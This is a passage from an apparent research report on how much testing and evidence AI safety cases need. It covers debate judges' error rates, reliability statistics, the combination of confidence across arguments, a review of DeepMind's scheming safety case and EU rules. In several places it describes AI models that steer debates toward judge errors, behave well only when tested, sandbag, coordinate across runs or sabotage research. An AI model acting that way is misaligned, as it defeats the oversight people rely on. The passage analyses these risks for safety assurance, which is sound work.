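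Even a small error rate can be dangerous if a debater can steer disputes towards the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of small claims, and a dishonest debater can steer a debate to any of 100 different claims. If the errors are independent, the judge has a 63% chance of being wrong about at least one of those claims. An experiment that sampled claims at random would still measure the judge's accuracy as 99%.

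Voudouris, Witte and Akata analysed this danger in a 2026 theoretical paper on debates that break a question into smaller claims. As Carro and colleagues describe it, the paper shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and proposes diverse juries as a possible remedy. In the example, if three judges each made independent errors on 1% of claims and decided by majority vote, the chance that the debater could reach a claim the jury gets wrong would fall from 63% to about 3%. If all three made the same errors, it would stay at 63%.

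Juries of similar models may offer little of this protection. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-model jury was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that majority votes among copies of one model preserved a belief that most of the copies shared. People's mistakes may overlap less, but everyone a developer would think of asking could share some biases, such as optimism about safety schemes. Carro and colleagues also note that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so their jury results describe average performance, not the worst claim that a debater could persuade a jury to accept.

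## How many trials a claim about error rates needs

Debate experiments usually report p-values, which help show whether one method beat another. The debate safety case needs evidence that the agent's error rate is below a limit, ε, which takes a different calculation and usually far more trials.

### Beating a baseline and staying below a limit

In the main debate group studied by Carro and colleagues, 23 people changed their answers, 19 of them to the right one. If debate had no effect on accuracy, each would have been equally likely to switch in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time. Correcting for the number of tests the researchers ran raises this probability, called a p-value, to 2.8%. That is still below the usual 5% threshold, so debate probably helped.

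This calculation ignores the 69 people who kept their answers. To estimate the error rate, we have to count all 92 people in the group. Of these, 39 ended up with the wrong answer, which is 42%, with a 95% interval from 33% to 53%.

The abstract gives a total of 507 participants shortly before it reports this result, but that total covers five experiments. Someone who used 507 to calculate the interval would get 38% to 47%, and would wrongly conclude that people who had read a debate were clearly better than guessing.

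Researchers also choose sample sizes with comparisons in mind. Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that 200 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. A few hundred people can be enough to detect such an effect but far too few to show that errors are rare.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that a system makes no errors at all in a test. If its true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p*, a developer needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

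(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The top of this fraction is about −3, and for small *p* the bottom is about −*p*, so

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table shows how many trials it requires, and how many more are needed for higher confidence or to allow for one error.

| Claim about the error rate | Flawless trials, 95% confidence | Flawless trials, 99% confidence | Trials with one error, 95% confidence |
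|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | 120 | 180 | 190 |
| Below 1% | 300 | 460 | 470 |
| Below one in a thousand | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 |
| Below one in ten thousand | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 |

Elasky and colleagues used a set of 120 logic puzzles. Even if a judge ruled correctly on all of them, the result would support only the claim that the judge's error rate is below 2.5%.

"95% confidence" means that a system with an error rate of *p* or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that the claim has a 95% probability of being true.

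A claim that errors are very rare is much easier to refute than to support. If the true error rate were one in ten thousand, there would be only a 1% chance of seeing any errors in 100 trials. One error in 100 trials is therefore strong evidence against a claimed rate of one in ten thousand, but 100 trials without an error are hardly any evidence for it.

### How small ε has to be

If the research agent in the debate safety case takes 100,000 actions before the developers reset its datacentre, and ten bad actions are enough to cause unacceptable harm, then ε must be below one in ten thousand just to keep the expected number of bad actions below ten. Supporting that bound takes about 30,000 error-free trials.

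Even that isn't enough, because the actual number of errors varies around the average. If the expected number is ten and the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is 54%. To reduce that chance to one in a thousand, the expected number has to be about three. That corresponds to an error rate of 3 in 100,000, which would take about 100,000 trials without an error to support.

Buhl and colleagues call this step of their argument straightforward and suggest using probability distributions for the error rate and for the number of bad actions that sabotage requires. The arithmetic is easy given the error rate, but they leave open what should count as an "action". It could be a single command or a whole experiment, and the choice changes the number of actions, the error rate and the number of bad actions needed for sabotage. The developer has to use the same unit in the tests as in the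 argument.

Published error rates for judges are nowhere near one in ten thousand. These intervals assume that the trials are independent:

| Result | Trials | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, people after consultancy | 80 | 51% | 40% to 62% |
| Carro and colleagues, people after debate | 92 | 42% | 33% to 53% |
| Michael and colleagues, debates between people | 154 | 16% | 11% to 23% |
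| Jain and colleagues, people and AI combined | 1,918 | 8.7% | 7.5% to 10% |

The lowest of these rates is 870 times too high. Discarding doubtful verdicts helps, but not nearly enough. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts in which people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 27.6% remained, and a quarter of those were wrong.

Since a judge's error rate is not ε, the developer has to measure the agent's own errors, which requires people who can recognise them. Where such people exist, thirty thousand trials are feasible. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each action, the work would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years for one person, which a large company could pay for. It is harder to ensure that the trials satisfy the assumptions behind the rule.

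### What breaks the rule

Suppose a developer writes 300 problems and makes 100 variants of each, for a total of 30,000 questions. If the agent gets either all the variants of a problem right or all of them wrong, depending on whether it understands the problem, the questions are clustered and provide only 300 independent trials. A flawless result then supports the claim that the error rate is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.01%.

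Clustering does not always matter this much. When Carro and colleagues allowed for clustering within their ten topics, their interval for the accuracy of people who answered a related question after a debate was 49% to 67%. Treating every answer as independent gives nearly the same interval, 48% to 68%. With only ten topics, this is weak evidence that other question sets would behave the same way.

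*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that wrongly assuming tests are independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because a program with an unacceptably high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how, if a system certainly has some faults, more flawless tests can eventually reduce confidence in a bound on its failure rate. A long flawless run may mean that the system is reliable, or that the tests are so alike that passing one means passing them all, and more passes make the second explanation more likely. Confidence cannot fall in this way if the system might be free of faults, but hardly anyone would believe that a language model might be.

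When a nuclear protection system fails a test, engineers repair it and start a new sequence of tests. An AI developer might instead retrain the agent on the questions it got wrong and then reuse them. A flawless result would then show mainly that the agent had learned those answers. Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents showed how easily repeated scoring turns a test set into a tuning set. The agent in the debate sketch also keeps training during deployment, so strictly speaking it is a new system after every update. Earlier trials count only if the developer can argue that the update did not make the agent worse.

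**Selection of the best run.** Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of an agent, each of which is wrong 1% of the time, and gives each one 300 new questions. Any single version has about a 5% chance of a flawless score, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 63%. If the developer reports only that version, its score does not support the claim "below 1%, with 95% confidence". One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of versions, which for 20 versions means about 6/*p* flawless trials instead of 3/*p*. Elasky et al. and Carro et al. applied a similar correction, the Holm correction, to their p-values. Both corrections require a count of every version tested, including the failures.

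**Noisy answer keys.** If 1% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect agent will appear to make 300 mistakes in 30,000 trials, and the developer can never show that its error rate is one in ten thousand. Missing real errors is more dangerous. If the people who check the agent's work notice only half of its errors, a flawless result supports a bound only half as strict, so the developer needs twice as many trials. Answer keys are a particular worry when they come from people with no special knowledge of the subject. Carro and colleagues took their true statements from reliable sources such as NASA, but no subject experts checked the pairs.

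The rule assumes that each case is as likely to occur in testing as in real use. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them breaks this assumption, and running more tests of the same kind does not help.

Errors may also cluster in a few runs. Suppose the agent takes one bad action per 100,000 on average. If its errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run of 100,000 actions is about one in nine million. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 and takes 100 bad actions in the other has the same average, and its chance of causing unacceptable harm in a given run is 1%.

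A developer who cannot rule this out has to treat each whole run as a single trial. Showing that fewer than one run in a thousand contains sabotage would take 3,000 runs without any, which means checking 300 million actions. The runs may not be independent either. Buhl and colleagues say their calculation works only if the agent cannot coordinate across runs, and they worry that copies of the same model might do so without communicating, because they are the same system.

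### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced a more extreme form of this problem decades ago. Regulators required that some flight-critical systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is not unreasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

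Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. They show that this observer should put the chance of a further *t* hours without failure at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half. A thousand flawless hours therefore give even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion flawless hours require a billion flawless hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

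An observer can reach a stronger conclusion only by starting with a strong belief, which needs its own scientific basis. A good record with earlier products provides only limited support. If a method has succeeded in all *n* trials and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A developer whose training method had produced five safe models in a row would still have to allow a one in seven chance that the sixth was unsafe, even assuming it was similar to the others.

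Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, reached the same conclusion from classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers would wait more than a million years on average to see it fail. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

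Butler and Finelli also consider whether engineers could avoid the problem by having separate teams write several programs, running them side by side, and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If three programs each fail once in a million executions and their failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But testers cannot establish that the failures are independent. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails about once in 100,000 hours, so two would fail together roughly once in ten billion hours if their failures were independent. If they instead failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts.

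The debate sketch has a similar weakness. The developer accepts a research paper only if it passes several debates. If three debates each missed a tenth of false papers and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss only one false paper in a thousand. But the debates use copies of the same model, and their judges may share biases, so all three could miss as many as one in ten.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. Testers can simulate centuries of use in a reasonable time if the system has to respond only rarely and each test runs quickly. For a system that receives one input a month, at a tenth of a second per test, they calculate that testing would take 16 days. AI systems partly fit this description, since a company can run thousands of copies in parallel. But someone still has to check the results, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the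 program.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made much longer tests possible, but say that the trustworthiness of whatever judges whether each result is correct then becomes a more important limit. They also say that how much anyone can show about software depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. Contrary to a common misreading, they never proposed a fixed ceiling, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

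It may therefore be possible in principle to support an ε of one in ten thousand. The argument applies fully when a single mistake could be catastrophic. Buhl, Sett and colleagues used a yearly limit of one in ten million as an illustration, and supporting that limit would take about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe.

### Starting from a partial belief

Testing alone cannot support very strong claims, so assessors have to combine test results with what they already believe. In Bayesian statistics, they express that belief as a prior, a probability distribution over possible error rates, and update it with the results. Few experts can describe a whole distribution, and if they invent one, it may determine the conclusion. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors specify only part of a prior, then use the complete prior that fits that part and gives the most pessimistic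 result.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, work out the simplest version. An expert has a doubt of *x* that the failure rate is below *y*. Before any tests, the worst case is that the rate is exactly *y* if the expert is right and 100% if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next occasion is then

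*x* + *y* − *xy*

Even an expert who is 90% sure that an agent errs at most once in 20,000 actions has to allow for a 10% chance that the agent's next action will be an error.

Flawless trials quickly improve the worst case, because a system that nearly always fails could not have passed them. The worst case is now a system whose error rate is just high enough to matter but low enough to have passed. For small error rates, Bishop and colleagues' formula simplifies to about *y* + *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of flawless trials and *c* depends only on the expert's doubt. The table applies this to the agent in the example, with *y* set at one in 20,000.

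| Confidence beforehand that the agent errs at most once in 20,000 actions | *c* | Flawless trials needed to bring the worst-case chance of error on the next action down to one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.039 | 800 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 5,600 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 22,000 |

An expert who is already 90% confident needs only about 800 trials to bring the expected number of bad actions in 100,000 down to ten, even in the worst case. Those trials support a limit on the average error rate across all the rates the expert still considers possible. The 30,000 trials support a different claim, a limit on the error rate itself at 95% confidence, without any prior belief.

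The result also depends mostly on the 90% confidence. The published debate results do not justify that much confidence in such a low error rate, so the developer would have to support it another way, such as with a proof whose conditions it had checked. The worst case never falls below *y* however many flawless trials follow, so the expert's first statement limits how low an error rate anyone can later claim.

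The method is conservative only for the prediction it was used to make, because different predictions have different worst-case priors, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The table gives conservative figures for the expected number of bad actions, but a developer who wanted the probability of ten or more would have to find the worst-case prior for that prediction. The calculation also assumes independent trials. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can have a large effect, although assessors can include their doubts about independence in the calculation.

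Bishop and colleagues show that an expert can get below *y* by giving some probability to the system having no faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, describe a theory of certification based on this idea, in which good development practice raises the probability that a program is fault-free. This approach does not suit the agent, since the debate argument itself implies that some errors should be expected from it. It might suit a simple component around the agent, such as the program that resets the datacentre.

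### When a looser bound is enough

A developer can often relax the requirement instead of gathering more evidence. If the agent took only 1,000 actions between resets, and sabotage still required ten bad actions, an error rate just under 1% would keep the expected number below ten. Showing that takes about 300 flawless trials. Reducing the chance of ten or more bad actions to one in a thousand would require an error rate of about 0.3%, which takes about 1,000 flawless trials to show. Both figures still assume that errors are independent and that the resets work.

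A separate safeguard can also lower the reliability that a system must be shown to have. The designers of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain originally required that its software-based protection system fail at most once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided backup protection. Regulators accepted the less strict figure, and later testing supported it with high confidence. An AI developer could try the same approach, but only if the separate safeguard, such as a physical limit on what can leave the datacentre, does not share the weaknesses of the debates.

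Some uses do not need a strict limit on the error rate. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk if the surgeons it replaced made many mistakes. Similarly, an agent that makes honest errors in research may be acceptable if it errs no more often than a human researcher and colleagues check its findings before anything important depends on them. The comparison with human error rates does not apply to deliberate sabotage.

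## How doubt adds up across a safety argument

Even a flawless test supports only one claim at a stated level of confidence. A safety argument contains many claims, each open to some doubt, and anyone deciding whether to deploy a system needs to know how much confidence remains after combining those doubts.

### A probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

Suppose a developer claims that an agent errs on fewer than one action in 10,000, and is 90% sure of this. The error rate describes the agent, while the 90% describes how strong the developer's case for the claim is. That confidence would fall if someone found a mistake in the test log, even if the agent hadn't changed. Barrett and colleagues compare this kind of confidence to the record of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine have been right 19 times out of 20, which measures how far to trust the forecast.

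A developer can often gain confidence by making a weaker claim. This matters most when the claim contains a very small probability. Someone who is 95% sure that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten million still has 5% doubt, which is 500,000 times the figure in the claim.

Doubt also raises the failure rate that a decision-maker should expect. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an assessor who thinks a system's most likely failure rate is 0.3%. The true rate could be far higher, but it cannot be below zero. In their model, if the assessor is only 67% confident that the rate is below 1%, the average of the rates the assessor considers possible is about 1%, over three times the most likely one. They also asked 12 experts to judge a real safety function. Three had strong doubts. The others were about 90% confident that the failure rate was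 below 1%, but their judgements implied an average rate of about 1%. This supports a habit the paper reports among safety assessors of crediting a system with less reliability than the evidence suggests because they are unsure of the evidence.

### Adding doubts or multiplying confidence

Barrett and colleagues tried two ways of combining confidence from the Assurance 2.0 framework on the emergency-shutdown branch of their cyber safety case. To take a system offline within seven days of a new type of attack, the developer has to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five and shut the system down within one. Each of these three claims needs evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is relevant. The argument also needs a side-claim that the steps follow one another without delay, which makes seven components.

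The **product method** multiplies the confidence in each component:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The **sum-of-doubts method** adds up how far each component falls short of certainty, and subtracts the total from 1:

P ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

If confidence in the three pieces of evidence is 60%, 90% and 80% (invented figures), and there is some doubt about the side-claims, the product method gives about 20% confidence in the whole branch. The sum-of-doubts method gives zero confidence, because the doubts total more than 100%.

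For the developer to be 95% confident overall, the seven doubts can total at most 5%. If they are equal, each can be at most about 0.7%, so the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in every component. The product method gives almost the same answer, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. One component is the claim that executives would shut down a profitable system, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would make anyone 99.3% sure of that. The branch is also only a small part of the full safety case.

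The product method assumes that the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues list this as an assumption of the sum of doubts too, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that the sum gives a valid lower limit however the doubts are related. Bloomfield and Rushby, who created the framework, no longer recommend either method for general use. Under both methods, adding an uncertain claim lowers the result, so a thorough argument can score worse than a sketchy one. Neither method accounts for why an argument has several parts. The table shows the results for three claims, held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence, when they support a conclusion in different ways.

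| How the three claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All three must hold, and nobody knows how they are related | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All three must hold, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | Average | 85% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but they overlap completely | Highest of the three | 90% |
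| Each supports the whole conclusion, and their doubts are independent | Product of the doubts, subtracted from 1 | 99.7% |

A developer who chose the calculation after seeing the results could report almost any figure between 55% and 99.7%. Reviewers therefore need to agree on the structure of the argument before they look at the numbers. For the shutdown example, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplication is right, because each step is defined as following the success of the previous one.

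The numbers for the individual components are also hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues had 50 instances of a small OpenAI model play experts in different fields and revise their estimates over several rounds. The resulting estimate of the chance that developers would be reluctant to shut a system down was 67%, and ten repetitions of the whole procedure gave similar answers. But agreement among copies of one model shows that the method is consistent, not that it is accurate. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantifying confidence and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby still consider the numbers useful for comparing arguments and finding their weakest parts.

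### Four steps from an experiment to a deployed system

Every step in an argument from an oversight experiment to deployment has to hold, so we can multiply the confidences in the steps. The confidences below are invented, and each assumes that the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Confidence | Confidence in the argument so far |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment measured the judges' accuracy correctly | 95% | 95% |
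| The result transfers to the deployed model and its real work | 70% | 67% |
| The result survives training against the overseer | 60% | 40% |
| The errors that remain are tolerable in this setting | 50% | 20% |

The last value is generous, since published error rates for judges are hundreds of times higher than UK AISI's debate sketch could allow for its research agent. Even with that value, the four claims, which each seem at least as likely as not, together give only 20% confidence in the whole argument. To reach 95%, the developer would need nearly 99% confidence in each claim.

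The table also shows where more research would help. A larger and cleaner version of the same experiment could at best raise the first value to 100%, which would lift the total from 20% to 21%. Raising the last value to 80%, perhaps by restricting what the agent can do, would lift the total to 32%.

If one step fails, the argument no longer shows that the system is safe, but the system may still be safe for another reason, such as good isolation from the internet. A total of 20% therefore does not mean that the system has an 80% chance of causing harm.

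### Supporting one claim with several arguments

A developer might reply that a safety case can support a claim with several arguments instead of a single chain, so that a flaw in one does not invalidate the case. Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument. The safety case for the Sizewell B reactor's protection software had two legs, one based on the quality of the design process and the other on direct evaluation of the finished system. If two arguments each leave a 30% doubt and their flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is only 9%.

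Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked out how much of this benefit survives when the flaws are related. In their example, each leg has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption, and even if the assumption is true, the evidence leaves a 10% doubt. One leg alone therefore gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% confidence. They assume, cautiously, that two sound legs are no better than one, so a second leg helps only when the first one's assumption is false. If *r* is the chance that both assumptions are false together, confidence in the claim is at least

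0.9 × (1 − *r*)

This comes to 89.1% if *r* is 1%, as it would be if the two assumptions were independent, and 85.5% if *r* is 5%. If the assumptions always fail together, *r* is 10% and the second leg adds nothing.

More evidence of the same kind does not solve this problem. Unlimited testing could remove the 10% doubt about the evidence, but confidence from one leg still could not exceed 90% because the assumption might be false. An oversight experiment with ten times as many questions has the same limitation if the questions are unlike the real work.

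Oversight experiments often share assumptions. Several of the best-known debate studies used the same collection of stories, and many studies use language models as judges. Suppose that two experiments each leave a 30% doubt about whether debate will help in deployment. If there is a 20% chance that a shared weakness, such as relying on quotations from a hidden text, invalidates both, and their other flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is about 21%, not the 9% it would be if they shared no weaknesses. Adding ten more experiments with the same weakness could not bring the chance that all of them fail below 20%.

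*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) gives a more detailed example, in which the claim is that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One leg of the argument is testing, which can mislead if the oracle (whatever decides whether each result is right) is faulty. The other is a mathematical check that the program matches its specification, which can mislead if the specification is wrong. With one set of assumed values, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt. Together they leave 4.5%, which is well below 12% but above the 1.4% that multiplying the two doubts would suggest.

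The benefit depends heavily on whether the specification and the oracle are wrong at the same time. In another of their examples, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. The two legs together leave a doubt of 0.02% if the oracle is always right in those cases, and 9.8% if it is always wrong.

Littlewood and Wright also found that favourable evidence can reduce confidence. In one case, 17,921 tests without a failure lowered confidence in the claim from 99.6% to 67%, because such a long run raised the probability that the oracle was faulty, which in turn raised the probability that the specification was bad. In another, adding a successful mathematical check to the tests reduced confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%, even though the check alone would have raised it. They do not know whether real experts would hold beliefs that lead to such results, but the same reasoning applies to oversight.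 If a critic finds no fault in thousands of a model's answers, the model may be very good or the critic may be missing its mistakes. If the critic is missing mistakes, any other evidence that relies on it also becomes doubtful.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask developers to justify the independence of their arguments and to discount the combined confidence by how sure they are of that independence. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence and automated analysis of the code gives 90%, which combine to 99.5% if the two are independent. With only 90% confidence in their independence, this falls to about 89.5%. The discount seems too harsh here, since 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and a developer who doubted the independence could rely on the tests. Still, a second oversight experiment deserves much less credit than a second argument that makes different assumptions,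 such as one about physical limits on what can leave the datacentre.

### How strongly a result supports a claim

A result is strong evidence for a claim if it is much more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

By Bayes' theorem, someone who sees the result should multiply their earlier odds on the claim by the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

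High confidence after a test does not show that the test was informative, because confidence may have been high already. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example, with invented values, in which a program's chance of being correct rises from 98.5% to 99.5% when it passes its tests. An incorrect program would pass a third of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only about 3.

Now take a debate experiment in which judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Suppose a reviewer starts with 40% confidence in each of two claims. These probabilities are again invented.

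| Claim | Chance of this result if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate helps judges like these on questions like these | 90% | 5% | 18 | 92% |
| Debate will still help after the deployed model has trained against its judge | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 50% |

The result settles the narrow claim but is only weak evidence for the second claim, which the safety case needs. If training would later teach the model to exploit the judge, an experiment with untrained models would probably have gone well anyway. A negative result would be more informative because, by the same figures, it is four times as likely if the second claim is false as if it is true. It would reduce confidence in that claim from 40% to 14%.

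An experiment that trained the model against its judge, as Google DeepMind's did, would better distinguish a true claim from a false one. If the judge had a 70% chance of staying accurate when the claim is true and a 20% chance when it is false, a result in which the judge stayed accurate would raise confidence in the claim from 40% to 70%.

Selective reporting weakens the evidence. If researchers try three independent set-ups and report only the most favourable, the chance of at least one positive result is 94% even if the second claim is false, so that result should raise the reviewer's confidence only from 40% to about 42%. Repeating a similar experiment also adds little. After one success with the story questions, a second success with similar models and judges is likely whether or not debate would survive training. Barrett and colleagues note that further evidence helps most when, given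 the earlier evidence, it would be unlikely if the claim were false.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a model could do this only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it. The company tested for both abilities and concluded that the model lacked them. This inability argument does not depend on an oversight method, but it requires a similar inference from test results to behaviour in deployment.

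Six people reviewed the case, each working about one day a week for three months. They published their findings in April 2026 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues). Most of the authors belong to the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, which also produced the 2025 work on confidence. One author, Robin Bloomfield, co-created the Assurance 2.0 framework that the review used. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

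The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then checked its logic, worked out ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three opposing arguments. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter a developer's bias towards showing that it is.

Some of the problems the reviewers found were in the wording. The safety case does not define "severe harm", so they had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. It covers "internal deployment" without specifying whether this means one research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It is also unclear whether the assessed system is the language model alone or the model with tools and long-term memory. Each choice changes how much harm is possible and how much confidence the argument has to provide.

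The reviewers judged how much more likely the test results were if each claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the company's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness. The tests were a narrow sample of what the model might do, and the company had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The reviewers did not publish numerical ratios because the values were too subjective and the evidence overlapped. The two people who did the weighing found that it helped them examine the evidence, but that the figures were not directly useful.

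They also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither required concealment. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold, and both events were accidents, so neither shows that a scheming model could deliberately do the same. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that ordinary checks can let through a single change that causes enormous damage.

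Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues recommend that developers supply reviewers with:

- the decision that the safety case is meant to support, and how long the case remains valid
- a precise definition of the harm it covers
- descriptions of the system, its users and its oversight
- the analysis of hazards and risks behind the case
- an assessment of the doubts that remain, and of which parts of the argument are weakest

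If some of this is confidential, they want trusted reviewers to have controlled access to it. They did not calculate overall confidence in the case because they think such a figure is useful only once an argument is logically sound and its known defeaters have been dealt with.

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether the company had used it to make one or meant it as exploratory research. They praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and possible weaknesses, and said its gaps reflect the state of the field.

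### Hazards missing from the argument

None of these calculations adds any doubt for a hazard that nobody thought to include in the safety case. In their March 2026 critique, Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI are especially open to this problem because they lack much of the risk management that should come first. Engineers in other industries identify hazards, assess and control the risks, and decide what level of risk is acceptable. They then use the safety case to record and defend that work. Without that work, a safety case can become what the field calls "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

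Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to cover a system's whole life. They object to writing separate cases for stages such as pretraining because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They also reject the suggestion, which they find in earlier work on AI safety cases, that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems. They think a careful organisation matters more when the system is more capable and opaque.

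Better risk management could change which oversight experiments a developer runs, though the developer would still need to show that test results carry over to deployment. A developer who began with a specific hazard, such as an agent planting bugs in safety research, would have reason to test judges on planted bugs before training the agent, and to change the training if the judges missed too many.

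## What companies and regulators accept as evidence

Laws in the European Union and California now require the largest AI developers to document how they manage severe risks, but developers still choose much of the evidence and largely decide what level of risk is acceptable. A developer that cites an oversight result therefore has to justify it by fairly general standards for testing and risk management.

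### What the European Code asks for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to deal with systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm such as cyberattacks or a loss of human control. Following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is one way for them to show compliance, although it is not conclusive evidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary but thinks its safety chapter may shape what people expect of AI developers worldwide.

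Companies that sign the Code must carry out a full risk assessment, at least before putting a model on the market. They identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment. They also run lighter tests during development, which need not meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation. An automatically calculated PGR could serve as one of these tests, but a developer who relied on it in the full assessment would have to meet those standards.

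METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used the Code to write a template for companies. Its standards for evaluations include internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A debate experiment has internal validity if debate itself caused the gain, rather than, for example, unhelpful instructions in the comparison condition. Elasky and colleagues halved debate's advantage by simplifying the judge's instructions, which shows why this needs checking. The template also covers safety margins, which leave room for error between a measurement and a limit. For example, a developer with a limit of a 1% error rate might require a measured rate of 0.5% or less.

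The Code also has rules on elicitation, the effort to get a model to perform at its best. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise both underperformance and deception by the model. They might give it more computing time, better tools or extra training. Elicitation matters for oversight because an overseer looks more effective when the model is bad at misleading people. In the study by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 misled judges far less often than human consultants did, so a developer who reported only GPT-4's results would have understated the danger from a more persuasive model.

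Signatories also acknowledge that they should keep assessing whether their safeguards work, and that the software around a model and the computing power available to it can affect this. A judge who can oversee an agent that works for a minute may be unable to do so when the same agent works for 12 hours. Signatories must reassess their whole risk framework at least once a year, or sooner if, for instance, a safeguard has become materially less effective. A developer therefore could not rely indefinitely on a debate result from before release.

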